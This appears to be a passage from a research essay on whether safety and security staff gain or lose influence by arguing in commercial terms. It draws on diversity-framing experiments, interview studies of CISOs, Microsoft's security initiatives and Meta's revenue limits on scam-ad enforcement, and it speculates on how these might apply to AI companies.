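Job seekers also encounter the commercial argument. Georgeac and Rattan (2023), in *The Business Case for Diversity Backfires*, used an algorithm to classify how Fortune 500 companies justify diversity, and found that far more made a commercial argument than a fairness one. They then ran five experiments in which members of under-represented groups read one of the two justifications and imagined working for the company.

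| Participants | Number | Effect of the business case |
|---|---|---|
| LGBTQ+ professionals | 151 | Expected to belong less and found the company less attractive than after reading the fairness case |
| Job seekers in science and technology | 371 | The same among women, but not among men |
| Women in science and technology | 509 | The same, and explained by a fear of being judged as members of their group |
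| African American students | 480 | Expected to belong less than after the fairness case or a neutral text |
| African American and white students | 1,019 | Repeated the previous result with a much smaller change of wording, and tested whether it extended to white students |

Georgeac and Rattan told *Time* that the fairness case raised the same fear slightly, though much less than the business case did. In *The hidden dangers of the business case for diversity*, they therefore advise companies to give no justification at all. A company that commits to something without justifying it implies that the matter isn't open to argument.

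These experiments measured what people expected and intended, but didn't track whether anyone took or left a job. The review *Disentangling the nuances of diversity ideologies* mentions one longer-term outcome, a link between the business case and larger gaps in graduation rates between white and Black students, but that link can't establish which caused which. Kukula (2024), in *Bridging the past or breaking from it*, notes that some studies of business and moral arguments for diversity found no significant effect.

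No one appears to have published an independent replication of Georgeac and Rattan's experiments, but a related finding has held up fairly well. Clearer Thinking's *Report #2* (2022) repeated a study in which companies that exaggerated their gender diversity seemed less sincere and made women more worried about how they would be treated. The replicators rated the study four out of five stars for replicability.

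Georgeac and Rattan's result probably doesn't apply to safety researchers. The business case put people off because it suggested that the company would stereotype them, and it didn't put off men in science and technology, who had less reason to fear this. A researcher who hears that her company values safety because it sells doesn't face that threat, but she might reasonably worry that the company will drop her project once it stops helping sales. That worry could make the people who care most about risks that are unprofitable to address the most likely to go elsewhere, but none of these experiments tested this.

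*Corporate diversity statements can backfire when they become the norm* (Petrova, 2025) reported that people who think every company has a diversity statement tend to attribute any one company's statement to outside pressure rather than its values. The heads of several large AI companies now claim that safety and speed go together, so recruits probably learn little about any of these companies from that claim. They would learn more from a decision that required a sacrifice, such as delaying a launch.

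### Would the results hold at an AI company?

Nobody ran any of these studies in an AI lab. Mayer and colleagues' result seems the most likely to apply there, because some AI companies have a stated mission that includes safety, and staff can quote it. But people who want to launch can quote it too. If a safety researcher argues that releasing a model early would betray the company's mission, a sales manager can reply that revenue pays for the safety research and keeps the company at the frontier. Moral language that fits the company's values then helps both sides, and the researcher may need evidence about the model more than better wording.

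The result probably wouldn't apply where no single manager can grant the request. If a dozen executives share a launch decision, each can feel that the guilt belongs mostly to the others. The result also might not apply where a release condition has a clear threshold, because the discussion would then be about whether the model has met it.

The experiments on frames and payoffs are harder to apply to safety teams, because they involved strangers meeting once, while safety staff work with the same product managers for years. Repetition could make the business frame habitual, until nobody thinks to ask for a safeguard that loses money. It could also build the trust that carry-over needs, if the team's commercial forecasts keep turning out right. The experiments also mostly compared one argument with another, whereas a team can use both, making the commercial argument where it is true and a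 moral one where it isn't.

A large company could test this on its own product managers. For a year, its safety team would emphasise revenue when making requests to half of them, chosen at random, and cite the company's public commitments when making the same requests to the other half. The team would then ask both groups for the same unprofitable safeguard and compare their answers. The company would have to keep the two groups from discussing the requests with each other, which is difficult in an office. With only forty managers, the test would also miss any difference that wasn't very large.

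## What happened to corporate security when it presented itself as helping the business?

The persuasion experiments lasted minutes, whereas heads of corporate security have spent years making the commercial argument to the same managers. For *Perfect is the Enemy of Good* (2025), Ruth, Rivera and colleagues interviewed 15 serving chief information security officers and one former one in the summer of 2023. All were in the United States, in technology, finance, health care or higher education. All 16 said that their job was to help the organisation meet its business goals, such as launching products or raising revenue. One said that "the purpose of seatbelts in cars is that cars can go faster", and that security likewise lets a business take new risks with confidence.

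These CISOs deliberately avoided aiming for perfect security. "My job isn't to make us the most secure," another CISO said. One thought a company scoring five out of five on a security rating was probably spending too much and might be blocking the business. A CISO who thinks like this has accepted a limited safety budget in advance, and will drop some requests before any manager has to refuse them.

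The CISOs may just have told the researchers what they usually tell chief executives. Ruth and colleagues call the CISOs' commercial outlook a philosophy rather than a veneer. But one participant said that some CISOs focused on compliance "wouldn't be right" for that kind of company. If companies hire CISOs who already think commercially, we can't tell from the interviews whether years of making the argument changed anybody's mind.

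The argument sometimes worked. One CISO got the board and top executives to put security first by pointing out that advertising is wasted if people don't feel safe on the platform, and that underspending would bring a federal penalty. Another persuaded developers to work on security early in a project by telling them it would save time on incidents later. A third stopped requiring regular password changes from staff who logged in with a hardware key, which pleased the staff and made the company safer.

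CISOs also protected their credibility by being careful what they asked for. One said that somebody who isn't always "crying wolf" can say that a problem is real and people will go and fix it. This resembles carry-over, but the CISO earns credibility through restraint and would lose it by asking for too much. The clearest example of a disruptive request in the study was an emergency upgrade of Outlook, the email program, which could have taken hours of work from a vast number of employees and needed senior leaders' support. But the upgrade fixed a severe vulnerability, so the company had a strong reason of its own to agree.

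### The fixes left undone

The CISOs mostly knew how to prevent the attacks they worried about. One said the problems that lead to break-ins largely have "known technical solutions". These solutions were often expensive or made somebody else's job harder.

| Measure | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Letting only approved software run, and limiting who can administer a computer | One CISO shelved it as "an administrative nightmare". Another adopted it, but had to approve engineers' requests almost immediately. A third let staff request administrator rights when they needed them. |
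| Stopping customer-support staff from looking at unrelated customers' data | Support teams wanted broad access for their investigations, and the controls were never strong enough to prevent abuse. |
| Rehearsing a realistic Gmail outage | The CISO skipped it for lack of time and of confidence that everything would come back online. |
| Blocking web addresses that contain database commands, a common sign of an attack | The CISO removed the protection from one application that used such commands in normal operation. |
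| Replacing old and dangerous systems | CISOs commonly put "protective padding" around them instead, because replacement was slow and costly. |

Some of these decisions were probably right. Denying a network engineer administrator rights during an outage may do more damage than the attacker the restriction would have stopped. The second CISO in the first row kept the measure by moving the extra work from the engineers to the security team. That can work for one or two measures, but a team with a fixed number of staff can't do it for all of them.

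The customer-support case is different because much of the harm falls on outsiders. If an employee looks up a former partner's address, the company may never find out, and the victim may not either. When Ruth and colleagues asked the CISOs about their leading risks, 14 of the 16 talked about interruptions to the business, ten about the brand and customers' trust, and six about fines and penalties. Harm to customers counts in that list only when customers notice it or a regulator punishes the company for it.

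The CISOs rarely had authority over the departments that would have to carry out a fix. Those departments had their own priorities, and one CISO described having to ask engineers to delay work that might make money and instead do work that would cost more. When the money ran out, some CISOs dropped the items at the bottom of their priority list.

A better business case might have saved some of the measures at the bottom, but CISOs find it hard to make one. "The things that you really want to know, we don't know how to measure," one told Ruth and colleagues. Even after a break-in, a CISO may not know whether a customer left because of it or because of two years of poor service. So CISOs measure what they can, such as blocked phishing emails, patching time, or finished projects. Some also ask whether security helps the company "sell more deals", which is easier to answer for a feature a buyer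 requested than for a precaution nobody outside the team has heard of.

Borrowing business language doesn't seem to be enough. *CISOs and Organisational Culture* (Ashenden and Sasse, 2013) reports interviews with five CISOs about their efforts to make staff behave securely. The CISOs talked of market segments, delivery channels and "the biggest bang for your buck". Under pressure to show a return on investment, they fell back on figures such as website visits, which they knew proved little. One wanted to make security "seem" properly integrated into the business.

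Ashenden and Sasse concluded that the CISOs lacked credibility, partly because they didn't expect the business to take them seriously. Five interviews about staff training are limited evidence, and the researchers didn't ask employees what they thought of the CISOs. But the conclusion fits the surveys by Mayer and colleagues, in which economic language made no difference.

### Certificates that customers demand

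A security team is in a much stronger position when a customer refuses to buy without a certificate. Ruth and colleagues found that European customers may ask for ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, while American companies often want a SOC 2 report, in which an auditor examines a supplier's controls. US government customers may require FedRAMP, a federal programme that authorises cloud services. The CISOs in the study dealt with a median of four such standards.

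The requirement acts as a release condition, because the company can't close deals with one group of customers until it has put the listed controls in place and an auditor has checked them. The CISO no longer has to prove that each control is worth its cost, because the contract is worth more than all of them together. Some CISOs "lead with the compliance requirement" when they ask for money because, as one put it, "you can't question it".

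But the certificate covers only the controls on the list. "You can be compliant and completely hackable," one CISO said. Another said that in a regulated company, leaders fund compliance and contractual promises first, and a CISO who gets any further money to manage the company's actual risks is doing well. Suppose a $5 million contract requires 80 controls, which cost $600,000 in total. The CISO's greatest worry is an old server that none of the controls cover and that would cost $200,000 to replace. If the security budget is $700,000, the company pays for the controls and passes its audit, but the remaining $100,000 isn't enough to replace the server.

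Customers also ask for things that do nothing for security. One company got certified to handle payment cards, although it held no card numbers, because its customers found that the certification simplified conversations with their own auditors. Another CISO had to assign staff to analyse logs by hand because a government contract prohibited automated analysis. Both security teams had the resources to do this work, but customers had decided some of what the teams worked on.

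About half of the CISOs nevertheless thought that compliance made security easier or was closely aligned with it. Half also thought that it slowed security down or couldn't guarantee it, and some evidently believed both. These views are compatible, because a company with weak security will usually be safer if it has to meet a minimum standard, while a company that already meets the standard may learn nothing from another audit. One CISO noted that regulators punish a company less for having a flaw than for not knowing about it and lacking working controls. This rewards good processes, which are easier to assess than the likelihood of a break-in.

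The law has a similar effect on boards. In *Where Are We On Cyber?*, by Opdenbusch, Hielscher and Sasse, a CISO says that regulation raises security's profile and that without it the subject "could get pushed down". This suggests that the commercial argument is less persuasive than its supporters hope, since CISOs still need regulation to help them get the board's attention.

### Boards that ask about money

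In the first half of 2021, Opdenbusch and colleagues interviewed 18 CISOs, executives, non-executive directors and consultants from some of the largest companies in Britain. Boards decided almost nothing about security except how much to spend on it. One CISO said that in two or three years the board had never dictated anything the company did. Another had lost count of how often directors had asked whether the budget was right. A third had told the board that security needed less money and should be challenged more.

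A board that treats security as a way to help the business gives a CISO resources, but no right to delay or block anything. The CISO can buy a system that restricts access to customers' records, but can't make the head of customer support accept the restriction. The board may think it has done its part because it has already approved the budget.

The directors had little choice but to trust what CISOs told them. Some were too embarrassed by their ignorance of technology to ask basic questions, and one CISO had trained the board to ask better ones. Opdenbusch and colleagues concluded that CISOs hold more power over boards than they realise, because they largely decide what directors learn. Strategic contingencies theory would predict such power for the only people who understand a threat.

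That power is real but narrow. Most of the CISOs reported to the head of information technology, and one never addressed the board but prepared material for the finance chief to present. One non-executive director estimated that a board has 16 hours a year to oversee the whole company. Influence over what directors hear in a few minutes of that time doesn't help a CISO much in a disagreement with a product manager.

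Shareholders added little pressure. Most participants said investors had never asked about security, although one CISO had seen their interest grow over three years. This counts against the idea that financial markets will reward a company for being safe, at least before anything has gone wrong.

CISOs expect to take the blame when something goes wrong. For *Cyber security is a dark art*, Da Silva and Jensen (2022) interviewed 15 CISOs and six senior leaders in 2019 and 2020. Many of the CISOs felt their position was precarious, and one said it was implicit in the role that "you're the guy" who gets fired after an incident. They were more confident that the company would keep its security function. One of the two researchers was a practising CISO who conducted all the interviews, which may have made participants more candid. The study doesn't count how many CISOs companies actually dismissed.

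A CISO may warn about a risk, give way for the sake of the business, and still lose the job when the risk leads to a break-in. One CISO told Ruth and colleagues that "all we can do is highlight" problems, because other people decide what to fix. Ashenden and Sasse suggested that some senior managers benefit from this arrangement, because appointing a specialist satisfies regulators and lets the managers hand over as much of their own responsibility as they can.

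Da Silva and Jensen also noticed that CISOs had a reason to keep their work mysterious. Several called security an art that depended on judgement and gut feeling, and the researchers remarked that "it is easier to replace a chemist than a soothsayer". The commercial argument instead encourages CISOs to explain their work in financial terms. A CISO who could put a reliable dollar figure on every safeguard would win more budget arguments, but would also be easier to replace, because anyone else could use the same figures to do the job.

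### Microsoft chooses security in 2002

Each interview shows one point in time, but Microsoft's history covers more than twenty years. In that period, its leaders twice told staff to put security before new features.

In 2001, the computer worms Code Red and Nimda spread through Microsoft's products. Michael Howard, a security specialist, recalled in Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022) that the worms led some customers to reconsider using the company's web server. That autumn, the security team for .NET, Microsoft's new platform for building software, found enough serious bugs that the company paused development. Engineers took security training and looked for more bugs.

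Howard and a colleague, David LeBlanc, had meanwhile written a book for programmers because product teams kept asking them the same questions. In December, Howard spent two hours explaining security flaws to Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, then gave him a copy. Gates read it over the following days and liked it. Sharing the routine part of their expertise freed Howard and LeBlanc to work on harder problems and, contrary to what Hickson's theory might suggest, did not appear to harm their standing.

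On 15 January 2002, Gates told every full-time Microsoft employee in a memo that when the company had to choose between adding features and fixing security problems, "we need to choose security" (reprinted in The Register, *MS' highest priority must be security*, 2002). He gave a commercial reason, that Microsoft's "great features won't matter unless customers trust our software". Fisher (2002), in *Gates: Security Over Features*, described Microsoft's security campaign as an effort to repair the company's reputation as the launch of .NET approached.

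The worms had shown customers that Microsoft's products were insecure, so the crisis itself made security worth money to the company. Gates's rank also mattered. Cherry (2002), in *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*, counted this as the company's third security initiative in a year and thought it had a better chance than the others, partly because it came from the top. The Register was more sceptical. Gates had cited a change to Outlook that blocked email viruses as a good example, and the Register's reporter replied that Microsoft had needed years of public humiliation to make it.

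Microsoft then gave up valuable development time. About 7,000 programmers were to stop development for February 2002 and take security training, according to a conference slide, USENIX's *Bill Gates M/S (1/15/2002)*, that cites *The New York Times*. That is almost 600 programmer-years. In April, Directions on Microsoft (2002), an analyst firm, warned that the initiative might delay the next round of products. Gates had used the commercial argument to slow development. He claimed that customers buy products they trust, which is compatible with shipping later, and Microsoft could wait when a company with a close rival might not have been able to.

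Outsiders found it hard to tell whether the effort was working. Schneier on Security's *Results, Not Resolutions* (2002) pointed out within days that progress towards trustworthiness is harder to measure than progress on a list of features. Microsoft responded by turning the campaign into a set of required steps called the Security Development Lifecycle. Programmers had to consider likely attacks while designing a product and test for flaws while building it. Security specialists then carried out a final security review before release to check whether the product was fit to ship.

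In early 2002, the security staff's authority rested on a recent crisis and on Gates's attention, both of which would fade. Under the Lifecycle, the final review was a condition of release, so a product group had to deal with the security staff every time it wanted to ship, even in a year without worms. Astley and Zajac associated this kind of fixed place in the workflow with power.

The process seems to have improved the products. James Forshaw, an outside researcher who won one of Microsoft's first prizes for security work, wrote in the anniversary article that exploitable bugs had become harder to find, though there were more places to look for them. Mark Russinovich, a senior engineer on Azure, Microsoft's cloud-computing business, wrote that his colleagues could build on the Lifecycle's tools instead of starting from scratch. Russinovich's account supports the stronger claim that safety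 work saves time later, but both men were writing for a company celebration, and the savings came years after the programmers had set aside their work.

### A flaw that customers couldn't see

In 2014, Microsoft broke up the Trustworthy Computing group and moved its work into other parts of the company, though the Lifecycle continued. The reorganisation removed a separate group whose leaders could argue for security without also having a product to sell. It isn't evidence of neglect by itself, because moving security staff closer to engineers can make them more useful.

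Satya Nadella also became chief executive that year and staked Microsoft's future on Azure, which was far behind Amazon's cloud business. A 2024 ProPublica investigation described the effect on the Microsoft Security Response Center, which decides which reported flaws the company needs to fix. Its members had once thought of themselves as "the conscience of the company", pressing for better security regardless of profit. Former employees said that product groups listened to the team more after Gates's memo, but that its influence later waned. Product managers' pay depended on releasing new features. A former member of the team said that people in Azure got promoted for "the next new shiny thing" and not for fixing security bugs.

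Andrew Harris, a Microsoft security specialist, saw how this affected an expensive fix. While investigating a 2016 break-in at another technology company, he found a weakness in a Microsoft product. The product let employees log in once to use programs both on their employer's own servers and in the cloud. An intruder already inside one of those servers could steal a key, forge login credentials and enter the cloud as almost anyone, leaving very little trace.

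The Response Center declined to act. Its staff argued that the attacker would first have to break into the customer's server, which they called the "security boundary". According to former employees, the term had no formal definition at the time, and outside researchers made T-shirts mocking it. Whoever decides what counts as a security flaw can keep a strict rule about fixing flaws from burdening a product group.

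Harris then went to the team that managed the product. He suggested that Microsoft tell customers to switch off the single login until it had a permanent solution. By his account, a product manager gave him several reasons for refusing:

- A public warning would tell attackers about the weakness.
- Federal employees, who had to log in with smart cards, would no longer be able to reach the cloud with them.
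- Upsetting the government could cost Microsoft one of the largest federal computing contracts ever.
- The single login was an advantage over Okta, a rival whose customers had to sign in twice.

Harris recalled hearing that this was "a business decision, not a technical one". He left in August 2020. Within months, US officials disclosed the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian hackers used the weakness to take data from several federal agencies, including the one that maintains America's nuclear weapons.

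Microsoft didn't dispute ProPublica's findings. It replied that protecting customers is always its highest priority, and that its assessment of the flaw had gone through several reviews and matched the industry consensus. In 2021 its president, Brad Smith, had told Congress that the attackers exploited no vulnerability in any Microsoft product or service, and that customers could have done more to protect themselves. Harris now works for a competitor, CrowdStrike, but three former colleagues remembered him complaining about the decision at the time. The product manager didn't return ProPublica's calls.

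The decision is easy to judge too harshly in hindsight. The Response Center had too few staff for the hundreds or even thousands of reports it received each month, and journalists don't investigate the reports it was right to reject. The worry about tipping off attackers was also reasonable, though Microsoft could perhaps have warned customers without giving details.

Still, the case exposes a weakness in Gates's commercial argument. In 2001 customers could see the worms, so fixing the products helped to win back their trust. Nobody outside Microsoft was complaining about the flaw Harris had found, and announcing it would have damaged trust that the company still had. A warning might also have endangered Microsoft's contract with the federal government, the customer most at risk. If the purpose of security is to keep customers confident, a manager can use that purpose to justify staying silent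 about a flaw as well as fixing it.

Microsoft's rules did not help Harris either, because the final security review gave security staff a say only before a product was released, and millions of people were already using this one. He needed a rule for released products that required Microsoft to warn customers or turn off the feature within a set time of confirming a serious flaw. Without such a rule, the product group faced no consequences for each month it delayed.

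### Choosing security again

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government broke into the Microsoft-hosted email accounts of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. They used a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016 and meant to retire in 2021. The key, together with another flaw, gave them access to almost any account on the company's Exchange Online service. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government officials and outside experts, called the intrusion preventable in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) and blamed a "cascade" of avoidable errors.

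The State Department, not Microsoft, detected the theft, using an alert that its staff had built on a log of who had opened which mailbox. The department could see that log only because it had bought a more expensive licence. Security had become a product that brought in revenue, as people who make the commercial argument promise it will, and customers who didn't pay for the extra logging had less chance of noticing an intruder. A security team that had justified the log by its sales would have had trouble arguing that every customer should get it free. The Board recommended that all cloud companies include basic logging at no additional charge.

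The Board also found that Microsoft's corporate culture "deprioritized" both investment in security and rigorous risk management. Other cloud companies, it found, had security controls that Microsoft lacked. Those companies were also trying to make money, so competition alone doesn't explain the failure. Microsoft wasn't short of security staff either, having said in 2022 that it employed more than 8,500 security experts.

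GeekWire reported that the Board believed Microsoft had "drifted away" from the priorities in Gates's memo. The Board advised the company to publish a plan with deadlines, hold senior officers accountable for it, and consider delaying new features until security had substantially improved. It also said teams should deal with security risks before deploying any new feature, which would amount to a company-wide release condition. But Microsoft could decide how far to follow these recommendations.

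Microsoft cooperated fully with the investigation, but in November 2023 it admitted that a public statement it had made about the cause was inaccurate, and it did not correct the statement until March 2024. After the Board reported, the company said that it was adopting the recommendations and that security came "above all else". Nadella told employees to "do security" if they faced a trade-off between security and another priority. Gates had given nearly the same order 22 years earlier. Both times, outsiders had already exposed Microsoft's failures, which suggests that crises did more to restore the security staff's authority than steady commercial benefit did.

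The new effort, called the Secure Future Initiative, differed from the old one because in May 2024 Microsoft tied part of its most senior executives' pay to progress on security. This addressed the problem former employees had described to ProPublica, that fixing bugs did nothing for a manager's career. It also changes the commercial argument, because an executive can now have a personal financial reason to accept a measure that loses the company money.

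The effect of this depends on the sums involved and on who sets the targets. An executive who would lose $200,000 for missing a security target but $500,000 for launching a product late still has more reason to launch on time. The executive may also prefer targets that are easy to meet, such as the number of employees trained. And a bonus for top executives does little for someone in Andrew Harris's position unless they pass the incentive down to the product managers who can say no to him.

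## How far could platform trust-and-safety teams act when enforcement cost revenue?

Andrew Harris wanted Microsoft to warn its customers. Trust-and-safety teams at advertising companies have a more awkward task, because the people they want to remove are often customers. Someone who buys Facebook ads for a fake investment scheme adds to Meta's revenue until a safety team stops them.

*Content Moderation Futures* (2025) cites a professional association's estimate that more than 100,000 people work in trust and safety worldwide, and Meta's reported figure of 40,000 for its combined safety and security staff. We can learn little from headcount about what these teams may do when a ban would cost money. The best evidence on that comes from internal Meta documents that Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters described in late 2025, in a prize-winning series that The Pulitzer Prizes reprinted. Meta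 spokesman Andy Stone said the documents gave "a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams".

### Charging suspected fraudsters more

In late 2024, Meta projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion. Stone called the estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads. Rima Amin, a security policy manager at Meta, later told a London conference that real scams "might" have made up 3–4% of revenue (The Media Leader, *Meta admits revenue from fraud and scam ads 'might' have accounted for*, 2026). That would be $5 billion to $7 billion, close to the documents' figure of $7 billion a year for ads with clear signs of fraud.

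Reuters found that Meta banned an advertiser only when its automated systems put the probability that it was a fraudster at 95% or more. At exactly that threshold, 20 bans would remove 19 fraudsters and one honest business, so Meta was treating losing one honest advertiser as about as bad as keeping 19 fraudsters. With a threshold of 80%, the ratio would be one to four. Some caution is reasonable, since a mistaken ban can ruin a small shop that depends on Facebook for customers, but Meta's accounts include the shop's spending and leave out fraud victims' losses.

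From 2024, Meta made suspected fraudsters below the threshold pay more to win the auctions in which advertisers compete for space. Suppose that 100 scam ads at $10 each brought in $1,000. If these "penalty bids" cut the number to 60 but raise the price to $14, users see 40% fewer scams and the company still earns $840. Stone said the aim was to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests showed fewer scam reports and a slight fall in total ad revenue. So Meta did accept a measure that lost it a little money.

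Meta also gave big spenders more chances. It would block a small advertiser for financial fraud only after at least eight flags, while some "High Value Accounts" could get more than 500 strikes and stay open.

The most explicit limit applied to the team that vetted questionable advertisers. According to a February 2025 document, in the first half of that year the team could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of total revenue, or about $135 million out of $90 billion. "We have specific revenue guardrails," the manager in charge wrote, urging caution. Stone said the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection document and was not a hard limit.

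Meta's other plans partly support Stone's reply. Executives aimed to cut the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025. That fall of 2.8 percentage points is almost nineteen times the guardrail, but the two figures could be consistent if the guardrail covered only one team's actions or counted only net losses. When Meta blocks an ad, another bidder gets the space, so the company loses only the difference between the two bids.

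Even a soft limit can change what people do, since staff whose manager has just reminded them of the guardrail will probably leave borderline cases alone. The limit was also small. If scams brought in 3% of revenue, the low end of Amin's range, the team could give up a sum equal to one-twentieth of that. Honest ads blocked by mistake counted toward the limit too, so if they made up a fifth of the blocked revenue, only $108 million was left for actual scams. More accurate detection would have let the team remove more fraud within the same limit, which is one of the two ways to get more safety in Redwood Research's model.

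Meta itself makes the commercial argument for trust-and-safety work. In an announcement quoted in PPC Land's *Meta removes 134 million scam ads in 2025 amid expanding fraud crisis*, the company said that scams "undermine trust in our entire advertising ecosystem", which is the foundation of its business. Rob Leathern, who once led Facebook's business integrity work, agreed, telling Lazarus (2025) in *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals 'disappointing' ad fraud epidemic* that ads work less well for every advertiser when people stop trusting them. Both are probably right, but the damage builds up slowly across millions of advertisers and nobody can say how much of it any one scam caused, whereas the money from a scam ad arrives at once and a manager can look up the amount.

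### The team that halved the problem

China's government blocks Facebook and Instagram but lets Chinese companies advertise on them to people abroad. Those companies brought Meta $18.4 billion in 2024, more than a tenth of its revenue. Meta calculated that about 19% of this money came from ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content, according to Reuters. In April 2024, staff warned the leaders of Meta's safety operations that the company needed to invest significantly to reduce growing harm.

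Meta set up an anti-fraud team for China, and during the second half of 2024 banned ads fell from 19% to 9% of its revenue from the country. Ten percentage points of that $18.4 billion in annual revenue is about $1.8 billion, before subtracting what other advertisers paid for the space. According to a document from late 2024, the team was then "asked to pause" its work as a result of an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck". Reuters couldn't establish what Mark Zuckerberg had said. Meta disbanded the team, let in new Chinese ad agencies that it had been keeping out, and shelved other measures that had worked in internal tests. By mid-2025 banned ads were back to about 16% of revenue from China.

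Stone said that Meta had always meant the team to be temporary and that Zuckerberg didn't order its disbanding. He said Zuckerberg told staff to redouble their efforts against scams and other high-risk harms everywhere, including in China. He also said that Meta's systems had blocked or removed 46 million ads from its Chinese business partners in 18 months. In a post that Lazarus quoted, Stone said the teams had doubled their goal for reducing fraud and that user reports of scam ads had fallen by well over half in 15 months.

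In February 2025, Meta's managers gave up the aim of making Chinese ads as clean as other countries' ads and decided only to try to "maintain the % of global harm" that came from China. Stone said Meta wanted to concentrate on the highest-risk harms worldwide. Companies often set up temporary teams, and Meta may have had worse problems elsewhere, so this could justify moving investigators to other work. But it doesn't explain why Meta readmitted the agencies, which it did to "unlock" revenue, according to a document.

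The fall in user reports is encouraging, but it is a doubtful measure because people who get no answer may stop reporting. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about fraudsters sending messages. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* questioned how much a decline in reports means given that estimate.

Safety staff did win one argument. The newly admitted agencies were bringing in $240 million a year, half of it from ads that broke Meta's rules. Staff built a dashboard to track the agencies and met weekly to review the worst of them. In late 2024 Meta again stopped admitting new agencies, and Stone gave the high rate of misconduct as the reason. So evidence of harm could still persuade Meta to give up revenue, at least when the harm was this concentrated.

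A decision in May 2025 shows how little the enforcement staff could do alone. They had found 800 Chinese accounts that ran $28 million of rule-breaking ads in a month. Over three-quarters of the spending came from accounts with special protection, which kept suspicious ads up until a human had checked them. One employee asked whether Meta would punish the large partners that controlled the accounts. A colleague said no, because "the revenue impact is too high". The staff instead proposed closing accounts worth $2.8 million a month, a tenth of the total, but first wanted to confirm that colleagues responsible for ad growth wouldn't object. Stone said that the figures weren't final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

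The enforcement staff in this case had already cut their request to what they thought the growth staff would accept, so nobody had to overrule them. Leathern suggested to Lazarus that the company measure how often each partner's ads break the rules and drop partners that stay above a threshold. This would shift the burden to the growth staff, who would have to argue for any exception.

### The price of knowing every advertiser

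A person could buy most ads on Facebook with just an account, which takes an email address or phone number, a name and a birthdate, so a banned fraudster could sign up again. Meta staff knew that checking every advertiser's identity would reduce scams, and thought the company could start doing so in any country within six weeks. But they estimated that the checks would cost about $2 billion and that blocking unverified advertisers could cost up to another 4.8% of total revenue, Reuters reported, or $7.9 billion on 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion. That percentage is 32 times the guardrail, so the vetting team could never have adopted the measure within its limit.

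Meta had already begun verifying political advertisers in 2018, after foreign buyers placed fake political ads during the 2016 election. It required an identity document and a confirmed US address. Leathern ran that work and expected the company to extend it to other advertisers. Google announced in 2020 that it would gradually verify all its advertisers, and by 2025 it had verified more than 90% of them. Meta instead adopted what its documents call a "reactive only" stance, under which it would verify all advertisers only where the law required it.

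The documents set out the financial case for waiting. Meta expected penalties of up to $1 billion over scam ads, but it earned $3.5 billion every six months from the scam ads with the highest legal risk. A November 2024 document said this revenue was almost certainly more than any settlement would cost. The same document said the company's leaders had decided to act only in response to impending regulation. Stone denied that this was company policy. He also said that verification is "not a silver bullet" and works best alongside other tools.

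Taiwan's regulators required Meta to verify all advertisers and threatened a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its profit in Taiwan, and the company rushed to comply before the deadline. The law worked as a release condition, since an ad couldn't run until Meta knew who was paying for it. Taiwan's digital ministry said that scam ads about investments fell by 96%, though it had also built its own detection system and a portal for reports. In Meta's own tests in places with such laws, verification alone cut scam ads by up to 29%.

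Some of the harm moved to other countries. When Meta couldn't show an unverified advertiser's ads in Taiwan, its systems showed them more often elsewhere. Staff noted that the revenue was "redistributed/rerouted" and that the same "would go for harm as well". This rerouting kept the law's cost to Meta low and made the law less useful to the rest of the world. The staff concluded that only global verification would solve the problem. Policy staff planned to announce it in 2025, but Meta's leadership changed its mind.

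Japan's officials had less effect because they were easier to satisfy. They judged Meta by searching its public ad library, so staff ran the searches officials were likely to make and deleted the scams they found, aiming to make them "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Stone saw nothing misleading in this, because deleting an ad from the library also removes it from Meta's platforms. That is a fair point, and the deletions must have spared some people in Japan from fraud. But staff were looking for ads that an official might see, which weren't necessarily the ones that cost victims the most.

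Meta has since moved a long way towards verifying its advertisers. In *Fighting Scammers and Protecting People With New Technology and Partnerships* (March 2026), Meta said that verified advertisers brought in 70% of its ad revenue, up from 55% in 2024, and would bring in 90% by the end of the year. When The Record asked why the goal wasn't 100%, Meta replied that verification works best as part of a "multi-layered, risk-based approach". It expects the remaining 10% to come from low-risk businesses such as local ice-cream shops. Meta's revenue passed $200 billion in 2025, so the unverified part could still be worth about $20 billion.

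State and local governments have tried to make scam ads more expensive for Meta. Santa Clara County in California sued in May 2026, alleging that Meta's guardrails blocked anti-scam work that cost too much (The Star, *California county sues Meta over scam ads*, 2026). In October, Rhode Island asked a court to take away Meta's profits from the ads and appoint a monitor (Stanciuc, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*, 2026). Such suits may fail. In a separate case over fake investment ads, a federal judge called Meta's arguments for dismissal "very compelling" (Law360, *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads*). Meta has also argued that its terms of service don't promise the "impossible task" of keeping all misleading content from users (MediaPost, *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit*, 2026).

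The European Union could do more to change Meta's incentives. On 3 December 2026, it announced a preliminary finding that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act by failing to protect users from scam ads. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) listed advertiser verification among the possible remedies. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover, which on Meta's 2025 revenue would be more than $12 billion. ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026) reported that Meta "firmly" rejected the findings and said it had taken down 159 million scam ads in a year and already used verification. If managers come to expect a fine of that size, Meta's safety staff will be able to argue that checking every advertiser saves money, which they couldn't argue in 2024, when the scams were just as harmful.

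### When advertisers wanted more enforcement

Honest advertisers sometimes demand stricter enforcement because they want to keep their ads away from content that would embarrass them, a concern known as "brand safety". In early 2017, The Times of London found big companies' ads running on extremist YouTube videos. The British government, AT&T, Verizon and many others withdrew their advertising. Google apologised, gave advertisers more control over where their ads appeared, and stopped placing ads on very small channels. By the end of the year, it had promised to have more than 10,000 people working on harmful content in 2018.

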